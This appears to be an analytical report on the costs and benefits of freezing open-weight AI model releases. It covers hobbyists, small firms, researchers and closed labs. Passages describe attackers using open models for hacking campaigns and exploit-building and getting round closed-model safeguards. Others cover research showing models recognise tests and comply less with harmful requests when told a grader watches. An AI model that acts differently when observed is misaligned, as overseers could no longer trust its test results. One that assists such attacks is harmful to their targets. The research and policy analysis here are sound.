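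## What would hobbyists, small firms and attackers lose?

In the first year of a freeze, hobbyists would notice little loss, but firms that compete using the newest open models would lose much more. Attackers would keep every model they have now but miss out on next year's open models, which would help them most against targets they can't break with today's models. Defenders who can't get the best closed models would also miss out on next year's open ones.

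### What fits on a home computer

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models that can run on a single gaming graphics card matched the closed frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 and has 32 GB of memory. The largest models in the comparison have about 33 billion parameters, which take up about 17 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

Epoch compared models on four measures: GPQA Diamond, the broad knowledge test MMLU-Pro, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, and LMArena, which rates models by having people vote between two answers. Its scores give these lags, counted to each open model's release:

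| Measure | Best model for one card | Score | First closed model to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | EXAONE 4.0 32B | 74 | o1 | 7 months |
| MMLU-Pro | EXAONE 4.0 32B | 82 | o1 | 7 months |
| Intelligence Index | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 53 | o3-mini | 6 months |
| LMArena | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,382 | o1 | 8 months |

The lag may be longer in everyday use because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, as Epoch warns. Compressing a model to fit on a graphics card can also make it slightly worse.

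Epoch AI had published no newer edition by the end of October 2026, and the other evidence is limited. Google's Gemma 4 31B fits on the same card and was 15.5 months behind on the ECI at its release, so the lag for home users may have grown since 2025. But the ECI uses a wider mix of tests, and Gemma may not be the best model of its size. The investor Tunguz is more optimistic, claiming that a version of Gemma 4 small enough for a phone matches GPT-4o, which was released 23 months earlier. He bases this on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises from 2021, so it is weak evidence about other tasks.

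### Why hobbyists would notice later

Measured by benchmark scores, a freeze would set home users back as much as anyone. At the end of November 2024, the best model that could run on a gaming card was Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, which scores 32 on the Intelligence Index in Epoch's table, 11 points below the best closed model. By the end of July 2025, the best closed model scored 68 and home users had Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored 53. If a freeze had begun at the end of November 2024, they would still have had QwQ-32B-Preview, and the gap would have been 36 points instead of 15.

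Home users have better models to move up to. Kimi K3 scores 15 points more than Gemma 4 31B on the ECI, which is about a year of progress at the frontier's recent pace. A hobbyist who outgrows Gemma could rent Kimi from a host, or buy more memory and run a mid-sized model. Someone with more patience could distil a large open model into a small one, as DeepSeek did with R1. But a start-up that sells a coding assistant built on Kimi K3.1 Pro already uses the best open model, so it has no better one to switch to. It would start falling behind as soon as a closed developer released a better model.

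Most downloads are also of models with under one billion parameters, which people wouldn't choose for difficult work. People use many of them for narrow jobs, such as sorting messages or finding similar documents, which will be no harder in a year.

Among hobbyists, those whose main interest is new models would notice a halt soonest. They could keep modifying older models, but under a strict freeze they couldn't publish the results.

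### How much do people use open models?

Nobody can count private use of downloaded models, because it isn't reported. The best public data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many open and closed models through one API. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models accounted for about 80 per cent of the tokens and more than 95 per cent of the revenue there.

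Open models' share has apparently grown since then. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* reports an OpenRouter snapshot from no later than July 2026 in which open-weight models produced 69.1 per cent of the tokens. That would be more than three times their 2025 share, although the two counts may classify models differently.

At the average prices of 2025, open models would have earned only about a fifth of the revenue while processing 69 per cent of the tokens. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1 per cent of the market, and its customers chose it partly to switch between models. Most companies are probably slower than those customers to try open models.

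### What open models save

Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones on average, according to Nagle and Yue. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* gives prices from the same research of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, a ratio of about eight. At those prices, a firm that uses a billion tokens a month would pay $1,860 for closed models or $230 for open ones.

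Nagle and Yue looked for cases where customers used a closed model although an open one scored higher on benchmarks and cost less. They estimate that if all these customers switched, average prices would fall by more than 70 per cent and the whole market would save about $24.8 billion in 2025, with a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

That figure is money customers could have saved but didn't, so it is easy to misuse in an argument about a freeze. Nagle and Yue also estimated that moving existing users of open models to closed ones would have cost an extra $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. This range is the better guide to what people were saving in 2025, and its upper end was about 3.5 per cent of a $35.1 billion market. If use has tripled since then, the savings have presumably grown as well.

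Both figures leave out a lot. Customers may have good reasons to stay with closed models that don't appear in benchmarks, and Eastwood says the $25 billion leaves out the cost of switching. On the other side, the data exclude models that people run themselves or have fine-tuned, and the calculation omits any pressure that free weights put on closed-model prices. Nagle is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, though his lower estimate hardly makes open models look good.

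A freeze would preserve the existing savings, because hosts could keep selling the old models at about the cost of computing, but it would prevent the next round of savings. In 2025 open models usually matched a new closed model within 13 weeks, down from 27 a year earlier, according to Eastwood. A firm with a task that only the newest closed model could do had to pay the high price for about three months before it could switch to an open one. During a freeze it would have to keep paying, at a cost of about $1,630 a month for a billion tokens, unless the closed developer cut its prices. Some cuts are likely, because the closed developers would still compete with each other.

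### What an API can replace

Someone who couldn't download the next open model could often use a closed one. Whether that would be good enough depends on why they wanted an open model.

| What the user wants | Closed model through an API | Open weights from before the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| the newest abilities | yes | no, and further behind each month |
| a low price | sometimes, but the developer sets it | yes, because hosts compete |
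| records that stay in the building | no | yes, on the user's own machine |
| work without a connection | no | yes, on the user's own machine |
| the same version for years | only while the developer offers it | yes |

Many small firms use open models through a host, so they already send their data to another company and would lose little privacy by moving to a closed API. But they would lose the ability to take the same model to another supplier, which matters when a closed model becomes unavailable, as Claude Fable 5 did for nineteen days in June.

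A freeze would be hardest on users whose data can't leave their own machines, such as a small law firm with confidential files. The firm could keep using a late-2026 model, and for summarising contracts that may be fine for years. But it couldn't get anything better unless a closed developer installed its model on the firm's own servers, and a developer would have more reason to do this for a bank than for a firm of ten people.

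### Attackers who already use open models

A China-linked group that CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA carried out the attacks with a DeepSeek model that the company reported in October 2026. The group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and 19 organisations in the United States, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*. The attackers ran the model through ARTEX, a freely published program that lets a language model operate hacking tools. CrowdStrike thinks this let one operator attack more targets at once than they could by hand.

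CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside the networks of only nine of the 200 organisations in the campaign, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. A human gave the instructions throughout.

It is also unclear how much the attackers gained from DeepSeek's weights being open. Published reports don't establish whether the attackers ran a downloaded copy or used an API. If they used DeepSeek's API, the company could in principle have closed their account, and a release freeze would have made no difference. ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the group used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

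ARTEX shows, on a small scale, why recalling weights is difficult. Its developer withdrew the code in October because people were misusing it, but iTnews reports that copies still circulate, including a paid edition.

Wider evidence suggests that DeepSeek is popular with Chinese hackers. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, said in August that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5 couldn't always tell which model the hackers used, and attacks could have risen for other reasons. The firm had seen no incident involving the much stronger Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run.

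This suggests that a model's score is a poor guide to how much attackers will use it. These attackers chose a cheap model that rarely refused and was good enough, and they could keep using it after a freeze on new releases.

### The Firefox test

More worryingly, in a laboratory test by Epoch AI, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Firefox, like many open-source projects, has public code, so anyone can see a fix and try to exploit the flaw before the update reaches users.

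The open model GLM 5.3 needed 12 to 48 hours per Firefox release to produce an exploit, according to iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Each exploit could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page. Epoch's researchers gave the model the browser version and the public code changes, but it did the rest without help.

The six successes weren't independent, so they are weaker evidence than they look. According to iXBT, all of them relied on the same unpublished flaw, which the model found again each time. Mozilla, the developer of Firefox, fixed it on 27 October after Epoch reported it. Epoch also spent about $100,000 trying the same thing on Chrome and failed. The $1,000 presumably excludes the researchers' time preparing the test. Even so, for roughly that amount, an openly available model has now done work that took a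 specialist a few years ago.

### What do open weights add?

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue for measuring an open model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what attackers could do anyway with closed models, search engines or ordinary tools. Showing that someone could misuse the model isn't enough to establish this. They ask what the threat is, what attackers can already do, which defences exist, what evidence there is of added harm, and how easily people could defend against it, and they want the assumptions behind each answer stated. In early 2024 they found too little research to establish the marginal risk for most of the misuses people worried about.

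More evidence is now available, at least for hacking. Closed models were the first to build working exploits in the Firefox test. In June Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had built them from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and that its public models could also build some with their safeguards off. On another exploit test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

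So GLM-5.3 widened access to a skill that already existed. Anthropic decides who may use Mythos Preview and keeps the safeguards on for everyone else, while anyone with the hardware can run GLM-5.3. How much this helps attackers depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work, and they don't always work. NDTV reports that a company selling hacking software used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank, and that another group used Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company's network. But TeamT5's chief analyst says that hackers need a lot more effort to get round the safeguards on Western models.

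Open models are also cheaper. One ARTEX intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens, according to iTnews. At the prices AISI paid in its long attack tests, that many tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $1,190 with Claude Opus 4.6. A government-backed group can afford either, but the difference could decide whether an attack is worthwhile for an amateur or a gang trying hundreds of targets. On single hacking tasks that both models could solve, V4-Pro cost 28 cents and Opus 4.5 about $12.50, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

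A freeze would protect people best from attacks that open models can't yet carry out. It can't remove GLM-5.3, so it only prevents whatever next year's open models would add to GLM-5.3 and to misused closed models. A stronger open model would make attacks somewhat faster and cheaper on targets that GLM-5.3 can already break, but it might help attackers much more against Chrome, which withstood $100,000 of attempts.

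Attackers could weaken that protection by improving the models they have. DeepSeek was useful to VAPOR PANDA partly because of the software around it, and a freeze on weights wouldn't stop anyone from writing better attack software. The failure on Chrome was also one team's result with one budget, and another team might do better with the same model.

### Time to prepare

The lag between closed and open models can give defenders time to prepare. Helen Toner, a researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Building a model with any given ability gets cheaper every year, so she thinks permanently preventing an ability from spreading is unrealistic. But defenders can use the time between the first laboratory reaching that ability and everyone having it, which she calls an adaptation buffer. AISI takes a similar view of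 the four-to-seven-month lag it measured in hacking skills.

Firefox is the best example of defenders using this time. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after it got access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous fourteen months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the better model and the company's improved methods for using such models. Mozilla had already fixed hundreds of flaws that attackers might have found with GLM-5.3 when Z.ai published that model's weights, less than five months after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview.

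Yet GLM-5.3 succeeded on every Firefox release that Epoch tried. Mozilla had used the time to clear old bugs, but the test exploited the delay between publishing a new fix and delivering it to users. Fixing more bugs may make that delay more dangerous, because each public fix gives attackers a clue about the bug it repairs. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, but that offers less protection when a model can work out the problem from the code. Epoch recommends delivering updates faster, which is a change to Mozilla's working practices that a model can't make for it.

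Whether five months is enough depends on what has to change. A browser can update itself on millions of computers within days. A hospital with old equipment may need years, and Amodei makes the same argument about vaccines. Open developers sometimes add a little time. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough time to warn people about particular flaws, but far too little to replace equipment.

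### Which defenders would gain

A freeze would lengthen the adaptation period for every ability that closed models reach after it begins. If other groups needed one to two and a half years to train an equivalent open model, as the earlier cost estimates suggest, defenders would have several times as long to adapt as they have now. They wouldn't get any more time for abilities that published models already have.

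The extra time is most useful to defenders who can use the newest closed models. Mozilla could find flaws in its own software because Anthropic chose to give it access to Mythos Preview. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software, or a security team in a country that American companies don't serve, might never get that access.

Open models are the obvious alternative for them, and by 2026 they were good enough for serious work. In June, the security company Graphistry said GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend for security work close to the frontier, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The same report describes hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get round the model's refusals. Hugging Face's staff fell back on GLM-5.2 in July.

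Under a freeze, a small security team using GLM-5.3 would be no worse off against a criminal with the same model, but it would fall behind a state with its own unpublished models or someone who had bypassed a closed model's safeguards. Those attackers' tools would keep improving while the team's stayed the same. Closed developers could prevent much of this disadvantage by giving many more defenders access to their security models. Without that access, a long freeze would protect large, well-connected organisations better than small ones.

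Lawful users would lose much less if developers removed hacking skills before publication, as Moonshot and Tencent have done, than if releases stopped. A hobbyist would still get the next Kimi, and a law firm could still run it on its own machines. Ding and Anderson report that recent Chinese models have become better at defence while losing some of their offensive ability. The two are hard to separate completely, because a defender has to find a flaw before fixing it. Someone with enough data and computing power could also train part of the missing skill back in. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing hacking material balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no current method can remove the risk entirely.

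## What would academic researchers lose?

Most academic research on language models could continue for a year or two after a release freeze, because much of it uses models that are already one or two years old. Researchers would mainly lose the chance to look inside models with new abilities. A strict freeze would also stop them from publishing the models they make themselves.

### Work that needs the weights

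*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts researchers' uses of language models into eight kinds. Only prompting, which means sending a model text and studying its answers, works as well on closed models as on open ones. Some APIs allow limited fine-tuning and inspection of a model's internals. The other uses, such as compressing a model or merging it with another, require the weights.

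*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) altered the numbers passing through eight open models, including Qwen2.5-7B, and tested whether the models could report the change. Their reports were no better than guesses. Yet a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the same internal numbers, detected the change with 95.8 per cent accuracy in one test and 75 per cent in another, where guessing gives 50. The models' failure matters to anyone who hopes to supervise a model by asking it about itself. Researchers with only API access could have asked the questions but not altered the numbers.

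Fine-tuning experiments are a less clear-cut case. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of Gonçalves and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama 3.2 on a collection of insecure code to measure how well it could find vulnerabilities. They might have managed something similar with a closed model. But a researcher who wants to test a new training method needs more than OpenAI's fine-tuning service offered when CSET checked. The service accepted at most 512 megabytes of data, had a handful of settings and did not show what changed inside the model.

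Researchers can also study how training changes behaviour by comparing versions of the same model. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 37 open models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Each model's score was its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training to follow instructions raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.15, while letting Qwen3 models reason at length made no reliable difference. Closed developers normally sell only the finished model, so outsiders can't compare Claude or GPT-6 Astra before and after instruction training.

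Replication requires a model that stays the same. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) claimed that models get predictably better at recognising tests as they get larger. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, looked for this pattern in 11 Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and didn't find it. Anyone who doubts Manek's result can download the same weights and the published code and rerun the experiment. Nobody can do that with a closed model after its developer retires it. Miller and colleagues describe a team that tested ChatGPT on mathematics and couldn't find out which version they were using.

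Privacy concerns can also rule out using an API. SkinGPT-4, which predates 2025, combines an image model with an open language model and was trained on doctors' notes and pictures of skin diseases.

### How many papers use open models?

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and identified 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 that used language models as research tools or studied them. In the first half of 2026, 44.0 per cent of papers that used a single family of models used an open one, and 87.2 per cent of papers that used several families included at least one open family. Across both groups, about 72 per cent of some 45,000 papers used an open family. Qwen alone appeared in 22.0 per cent of the single-family papers and 62.1 per cent of those that used several families.

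Many of these researchers didn't need the weights. For example, Wang and colleagues tested whether seven models, six of them open, suggest outdated code. Their test consisted of 28,125 prompts, which they could have sent through an API.

CSET's study comes closer to measuring researchers' need for model weights. Miller and colleagues reviewed 516 papers that mentioned one of eight open model families in the title or abstract, and found that 242 involved work that required the weights. About 67 per cent of these fine-tuned a model, 27 per cent examined its internals and 27 per cent compressed it, counting a paper once for each family it used. By contrast, all 129 papers in their sample that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 prompted the model. The team searched separately for papers that had fine-tuned a closed model, and found eight.

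The CSET shares cover only papers chosen because they needed weights, so they don't measure how much research overall needs them. The papers also date from 2019 to 2024 and are mostly about computer science. The proportion of research that actually depends on weights must be lower than 72 per cent, but neither study gives a figure.

Dependence on China also varies a great deal. Among 2026 papers that used a single model family, Dunivin estimates that 37.1 per cent of those from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open model, after adjusting for field and date. For papers with no visible link to China, the figure was 9.2 per cent, and another 18.5 per cent used open models from elsewhere. Thorbecke's warning that a Chinese cut-off could be devastating for research institutions abroad therefore seems too strong for studies that use one model family. It fits comparison studies better, since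 most of them include Qwen.

American and Chinese researchers rely on each other's open-weight models. A WIRED analysis of more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, found China's Qwen in more than 60 papers by American authors and Meta's Llama as a key element in more than 100 from Chinese institutions, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026).

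### What could researchers still do with old weights?

Academics rarely use the strongest open models even now. Dunivin counted 16,125 papers from the first half of 2026 that used a single model family, and only 19 of them used Kimi. Publication delays explain part of this, and hardware probably explains much of the rest. Most models in CSET's sample have between 7 and 70 billion parameters and can run on one or a few data-centre chips.

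The models in Manek's 2026 paper all came out in 2024, as did Qwen2.5-7B. A group that uses older models like these could keep moving to stronger ones for some time after a freeze. It would also have plenty left to examine in the models already released. Nayan and colleagues studied the internals of two small Gemma 3 models in most detail, partly because Gemma already had Gemma Scope, a set of tools that breaks a model's activity into separate features. Other researchers would have to build comparable tools for most newer models before they could study them the same way.

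Old models are often good enough for developing methods. In 2022, university researchers used GPT-2, then three years old, to demonstrate FlashAttention, a way to process long texts faster and with less memory. Other researchers have adopted it widely, and at least seven other papers in CSET's sample used it. The method was useful because it also worked on later models.

Researchers often publish the models they have compressed or fine-tuned so that others can check and build on them. If a strict freeze covered those models, a team that doubted a result would have to repeat the training from the published data and code, which costs more and may not produce an identical model. A freeze that applied only to models above a size threshold would avoid most of this harm.

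### Abilities that old models lack

Today's open models can recognise tests to some extent. In Nayan's study, 24 of the 37 models did so better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, while humans scored 0.819.

Some of that apparent skill was only familiarity with the layout of test questions. In a second set of prompts, the researchers varied the layout separately from the purpose, so that some ordinary requests looked like benchmark questions. The best score fell to 0.622, and Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 0.644 to 0.491, slightly worse than guessing. None of these models has more than 32 billion parameters. Larger open models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro may do better, and academics would still have those during a freeze.

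A model's ability to recognise tests matters for safety because the model might behave better in a test than in ordinary use. Across 35 open models, compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0 to 13.2 per cent when the prompt said a grader would assess the answer. But it fell further, to 12.2 per cent, when the prompt said the situation was real, so test awareness alone can't explain the whole effect.

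Researchers can sometimes build a missing ability into an old model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that prints a special marker when it takes a situation for a test. The researchers check whether various methods can predict the marker from the model's internal activity before it appears. The marker gives them a known answer to check against, which they wouldn't have with an ordinary model. But a habit trained into a small model may work differently from an ability that develops by itself in a much stronger one.

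Long autonomous work is much harder to imitate. If a model loses track of a project after a few hours, nobody can use it to study what a more capable model would do on the fifth day. By the earlier projection, after a year's freeze, closed models could handle tasks about twenty times as long as the best open models. Academics could still use an API to watch closed agents work, but they couldn't see the internal activity behind an agent's decision to break a rule.

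Outsiders already face this problem with closed models, but until now an open model with similar abilities has usually followed within months.

### Do findings carry over to newer models?

Researchers can rarely check directly whether a finding about an open model's internals also holds for a closed frontier model, because they would need access to the internals of both. Comparisons between open models are the next best evidence, and their results are mixed.

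Manek used linear probes to find where in each network the difference between tests and ordinary use shows up most clearly. He also asked the models directly to classify the same items. These are some of the results:

| Model | Best probe score (AUROC) | Position of the best layer | Correct when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 97% of the way through | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 56% | 59% |
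| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 3% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 89% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 30% | 51% |

The clearest signal is near the end of the network in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen but near the beginning in the 32-billion version, so a researcher who had studied only the smaller model would have expected it in the wrong place. The larger Gemma model did worse than the smaller one by both measures. If findings can change this much within a model family, researchers should be cautious about applying a result from Qwen to a closed model whose size and design they don't know.

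This is one short workshop paper, and its disagreement with the 2025 study is unresolved. Manek suggests that the earlier researchers saw a smooth trend because they tested only one or two sizes from most families. But they tested five sizes of Gemma 3, so that can't be the whole explanation. The earlier researchers also left out Qwen because its results looked anomalous. Nayan and colleagues found a weak trend in between, with AUROC rising by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. The three studies used different sets of models and different measures.

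Other findings have held up across very different models. In the introspection study, none of the eight models, drawn from seven laboratory families, could report changes to its own activity. A result this consistent is a better guide to the next model than the position of a signal in one network. Methods probably carry over best, as FlashAttention did. Researchers could therefore still use old weights to develop a probe, but they would have to retest it on each new model they applied it to.

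### Fully open models and public computers

AI2's Olmo and the Swiss consortium's Apertus are the most obvious substitutes for Qwen. Olmo is evidently suitable for experiments on a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used Olmo 3 alongside Qwen3, at about 7 to 8 billion parameters and at 32 billion. It identified the direction in each model's internal activity that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, then pushed the activity along that direction to see how the model's behaviour changed.

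Researchers can also use OLMo's published training data to trace a bias or a skill to the text the model learned from, which they couldn't do with any of the open models in CSET's sample.

A public institution could afford to train such a model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token of text, so a model with 32 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. At the price per operation implied by the unverified figure for Kimi K2 Thinking, the final training run would cost about $1.3 million. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would cost about $7 million. Salaries, data preparation and failed experiments would add to both figures.

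The main limitation of truly open-source models such as OLMo is that they are well behind the frontier, so they can't replace Kimi for studying new abilities. Few institutions also make them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), as quoted in disktnk's *10 chinese open weight model* (2025), found that open-weight models overtook truly open-source models for the first time in 2025. A freeze on all new weights would also stop the next OLMo, unless the order exempted it.

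Public computing programmes could help academics use the strong models that are already out. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro needs two eight-chip servers. If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, those servers cost $48 an hour, or about $8,000 a week. A funded laboratory could pay that for a short study, but most doctoral students couldn't. Fully fine-tuning the model would take several times as much memory. More public computing would give researchers better models early in a freeze, but not abilities that no published model has.

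Scheduled releases would be another option if the freeze allowed exceptions. The Manhattan Institute proposes that American laboratories publish capable open versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. In return, the laboratories would get antitrust protection for cooperating on security. Academics could tolerate a delay of about a year better than most users, since many of them already work with older models.

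### Could supervised access replace downloads?

Supporters of controlled access can argue that most safety research doesn't require publishing weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes white-box access, in which outside evaluators can read a closed model's internal activity, calculate how changes to its weights would affect its answers, and fine-tune it with their own methods. According to the paper, this allows the most accurate evaluations. The weights can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators work through a special API or on site.

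White-box access to a closed frontier model would be better than an open model for studying frontier abilities. A team with such access to GPT-6 Astra could study how Astra recognises tests without having to guess whether results from Qwen apply to it, and could start before an open model caught up. This would be less risky than releasing the model openly, but detailed access can still help someone reconstruct parts of a model or even its weights.

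Developers have offered little white-box access so far. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that most outside evaluators can only send a model requests and read its answers. Miller and colleagues expect developers to keep access limited, because more access could expose trade secrets and help competitors. Governments could make white-box access a condition of a freeze, but they would have to decide who qualifies and pay for supervision.

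Downloads would be hard to replace for ordinary research, even with a generous scheme. Dunivin counted more than 32,000 papers that used open models in the first half of 2026. A scheme that vets and supervises a few hundred expert teams could cover many of the most urgent safety questions, but it could not serve students trying out ideas or linguists studying grammar. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that sound conclusions often rest on information currently available only for open-weight models. They also advise researchers on reducing the problems of using closed models, so they don't rule those models out.

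Researchers would find it harder to secure independence than technical access. A developer that controls access could reject a project likely to embarrass it, and a critic would need the developer's permission to repeat a published experiment. An independent body could choose the projects, and developers could keep retired model versions available for replication. Neither measure would help researchers whose data can't leave their own machines.

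## Would a freeze slow or speed up the closed laboratories?

A release freeze would probably speed up or slow down the closed frontier by a few months at most, and it isn't clear which. Closed developers would face less competition from cheap models and might spend the extra income on training. They would also learn less from outsiders, especially if the freeze covered research papers as well as weights.

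### Do free models discourage investment?

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in July 2026 that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. If he is right, a freeze would speed up the closed laboratories. OpenAI sells closed models and would gain from weaker open competition, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but doesn't refute it.

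Nathan Lambert, who has built open models and argues for them, thinks Ball is right about the economics. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he writes that strong open models reduce closed developers' profit margins, which leaves less to reinvest. They also lead investors to expect lower long-run profits and put up less money for future models. Lambert expects this to delay the most powerful AI, though not to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

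Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* gives an example of how price cuts affect research funding. If a developer spends 50 cents on computing for every dollar of sales, the other 50 cents can pay for research, which costs the same however many customers there are. If competition forces a 20 per cent price cut, the developer has only 30 cents left on what used to sell for a dollar, and must sell two-thirds more to fund the same research. After a 50 per cent cut, nothing is left for research at any sales volume unless computing gets cheaper too. Hosts of open models also pay for computing, so they can't push prices to zero.

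Ball wrote in June that laboratories earn their money in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026). A freeze would lengthen that period only if open models ended it, but another closed model usually catches up first. By Epoch AI's count, no model since GPT-4 has led its index for much longer than three months, while open models take roughly four to six months to catch up.

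More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. That fits Ball's description, but customers moving from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 would produce the same figure even with no competitor involved.

### Stout's reply

Stout (2026) responds to Ball in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, written for the International Center for Law and Economics, an American research organisation. His main example is Linux, a free operating system that does much of what Windows and macOS do. Companies still built Android and much of the cloud-computing business on Linux, and earned their money from the services, data and applications around it.

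Stout also argues that Ball can't claim both that the frontier is valuable and that open weights will eliminate the investment needed to reach it. If customers keep paying for the best models, free ones are little threat, and if they switch, the best models weren't worth the extra price.

This leaves out the case in between, which seems the most likely. Customers might pay a high price for a new model for four months and much less afterwards. The model would still make a profit, but it would justify a smaller investment than one that sold at the high price for a year. Ball needs only this weaker claim to argue that open weights slow progress at the frontier.

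The Linux comparison also fits some companies better than others. Google and Amazon can earn money from their clouds whichever models customers run there. Anthropic says in its prospectus that "substantially all of our revenue" comes from AI tools, so it has much less other income to rely on if profits move to another part of the industry.

Another argument against open weights treats Chinese releases as dumping, which means selling below cost to damage a foreign industry. Stout thinks this strategy nearly defeats itself, because a laboratory that gives its models away can't easily raise prices later to recover the losses. According to Lambert, Alibaba won users with smaller open Qwen models and sold its largest ones only through its cloud, which suggests one way to try. In July, however, it promised open weights for the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8. Users can also keep the open models,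 which limits what Alibaba can charge for the others.

### Prices, revenue and investment since 2025

The price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, according to Morningstar figures in TechCentral.ie. OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model by 80 per cent in July, the month Kimi K3 came out, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 per cent in September. Open models probably contributed to these cuts, but closed developers were also competing with each other, and better chips and methods would have lowered prices anyway.

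Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were already switching to cheaper Chinese models before K3. On Vercel, a platform that routes requests to different models, open models handled 13 per cent of the text in April and more than half in August, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers apparently sent a lot of routine work to cheap models and kept paying for Claude where quality mattered more.

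Anthropic's revenue grew about fourteenfold, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Over the same period, its computing costs fell from 201 to 55 per cent of revenue. Anthropic's margins improved, whatever effect open models had on prices.

Growth then slowed from 145 per cent in the second quarter to 45 per cent in the third, just after K3 came out. This looks like evidence for Ball, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mostly to customers' dissatisfaction with several Claude models and to competition from OpenAI, whose GPT-6 Astra had impressed people. If he is right, a closed competitor slowed growth more than an open one did.

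Investors' reactions to K3 were brief or mixed. The Nasdaq share index fell 1.4 per cent on the Friday after the launch, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, though technology shares were already falling. Morningstar's *Kimi 3.0 Might Be a DeepSeek Moment* called the fall in Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft shares misplaced. In mid-August, a month after K3, Anthropic's shareholders were discussing a valuation of $2 trillion. The expected valuation later fell to about $1.5 trillion as growth slowed.

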